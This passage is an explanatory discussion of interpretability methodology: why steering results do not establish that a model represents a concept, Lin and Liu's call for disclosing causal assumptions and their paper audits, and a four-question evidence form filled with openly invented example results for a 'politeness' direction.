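Suppose steering along *v* raises the average politeness rating of a model's emails from 2.1 to 3.4 out of 5. This shows that *v* can be used to control politeness. Someone who writes "the model represents politeness" is making a stronger claim, that *v* corresponds to an internal variable the model uses to determine how polite its output is. Steering has not established this. Similarly, Borsboom's realism describes what users of a factor model are committed to, but doesn't prove them right.

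A direction that seems to represent gratitude might instead affect formality, or a mixture of gratitude and apology. It might work through a shortcut that the model does not normally take, and another direction might work equally well. Joshi and colleagues suggest three kinds of further evidence: the effect should carry over to different kinds of text, be specific to the concept, and combine with other edits as an account of the model's computation predicts. Each would rule out some of the alternatives.

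How many alternatives researchers must rule out depends on the task. Sorting texts into polite and rude requires only preserving the boundary between them. Steering may need only the right group of related directions, even if nobody can separate them. Editing one piece of knowledge may require identifying an individual item.

### Disclosing the assumptions

Even a precisely stated quantity depends on assumptions about the edit. In May 2026, Lin and Liu called for interpretability papers to disclose these assumptions, as economists do when they claim that one thing causes another. They would require authors to:

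1. say in the abstract whether they are claiming a cause or only an association;
2. name the method that is supposed to establish the cause;
3. list the assumptions in a section of their own, with reasons to believe each one;
4. test each core assumption, show how much the result depends on it, or say what finding would count against it;
5. explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

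Their example is Wang and colleagues' study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences about John and Mary. Wang and colleagues would have had to state that the heads they found account for every route to the answer, that patching does not open other routes, and that the logit difference measures the behaviour of interest. Makelov and colleagues later showed why the assumption that patching does not open other routes needs testing.

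Lin and Liu mainly object that researchers present a good score as if it were a reason to accept the causal claim. Of the ten papers they audited, five did this outright and three did it in part. The other two, which clearly separated the score from the claim, were mainly about the failings of such methods. In a second audit, two people classified 30 papers and found this practice in 19 under a strict rule and 26 under a looser one.

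These counts are rough. The two people agreed only moderately about substitution, and their agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was low (Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They also worked from titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they could not have found a section on assumptions in the main text. Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 papers had such a section, but the audit of ten is better evidence on that point because it examined the main texts.

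One objection to the proposal is that authors would paste the same paragraph into every paper. Lin and Liu reply that reviewers should look for assumptions that a result could contradict. Researchers can test "we assume that no other head takes over when we ablate this one", but not "we assume that our method is valid".

### A form with four lines

The short form below covers the requirements of Joshi and colleagues and of Lin and Liu, with one line for each of the four questions. Neither group proposes it. The entries are invented examples for the claim that direction *v* represents politeness in a model's emails to customers.

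| Question | Quantity and result | Edits and inputs | Explanations left over | Assumption that could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the component used? | Ablating *v* lowers politeness by 0.6 points out of 5. Random directions lower it by 0.05. | Mean ablation, 500 English emails | Other components may share the job. | The ablation does not open an unused route. |
| Do rivals do as well? | *v* has a larger effect than 98 of 99 rivals. | Steering within the natural range, with equal effort spent on tuning each rival | An untried mixture of directions may do better. | The researchers chose *v* without seeing the test emails. |
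| Is it one thing? | The change divided by the loading is between 0.47 and 0.53 for all four indicators. | Steering *v*, then each of two features that make it up | Some parts may move together under every edit tried. | The loadings from unsteered emails are accurate. |
| Does its name fit? | "Politeness" is right in 17 of the 20 cases where "formality" predicts something else. | New emails and chat messages, which people judge without knowing about the edit | A name that nobody proposed may fit better. | The judges agree about what counts as polite. |

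These results would support a fairly strong claim about English emails, that the model uses *v*, that steering with it works better than nearly all the alternatives tried, and that "politeness" describes its effects better than "formality". They would provide little evidence about other languages. A team that had only steered along *v* would leave most of the form blank, and should claim only that adding *v* makes the emails politer.

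Someone who wants politer emails may reasonably accept a weak third line, since a bundle of parts can still produce them. Someone who wants to monitor whether the model is being honest should be stricter, because the parts of a bundle may separate in untested situations. Researchers should not add the lines into a single score, because a direction with an excellent name and no effect when ablated may accompany the behaviour without causing it, however well it does on the other three lines.
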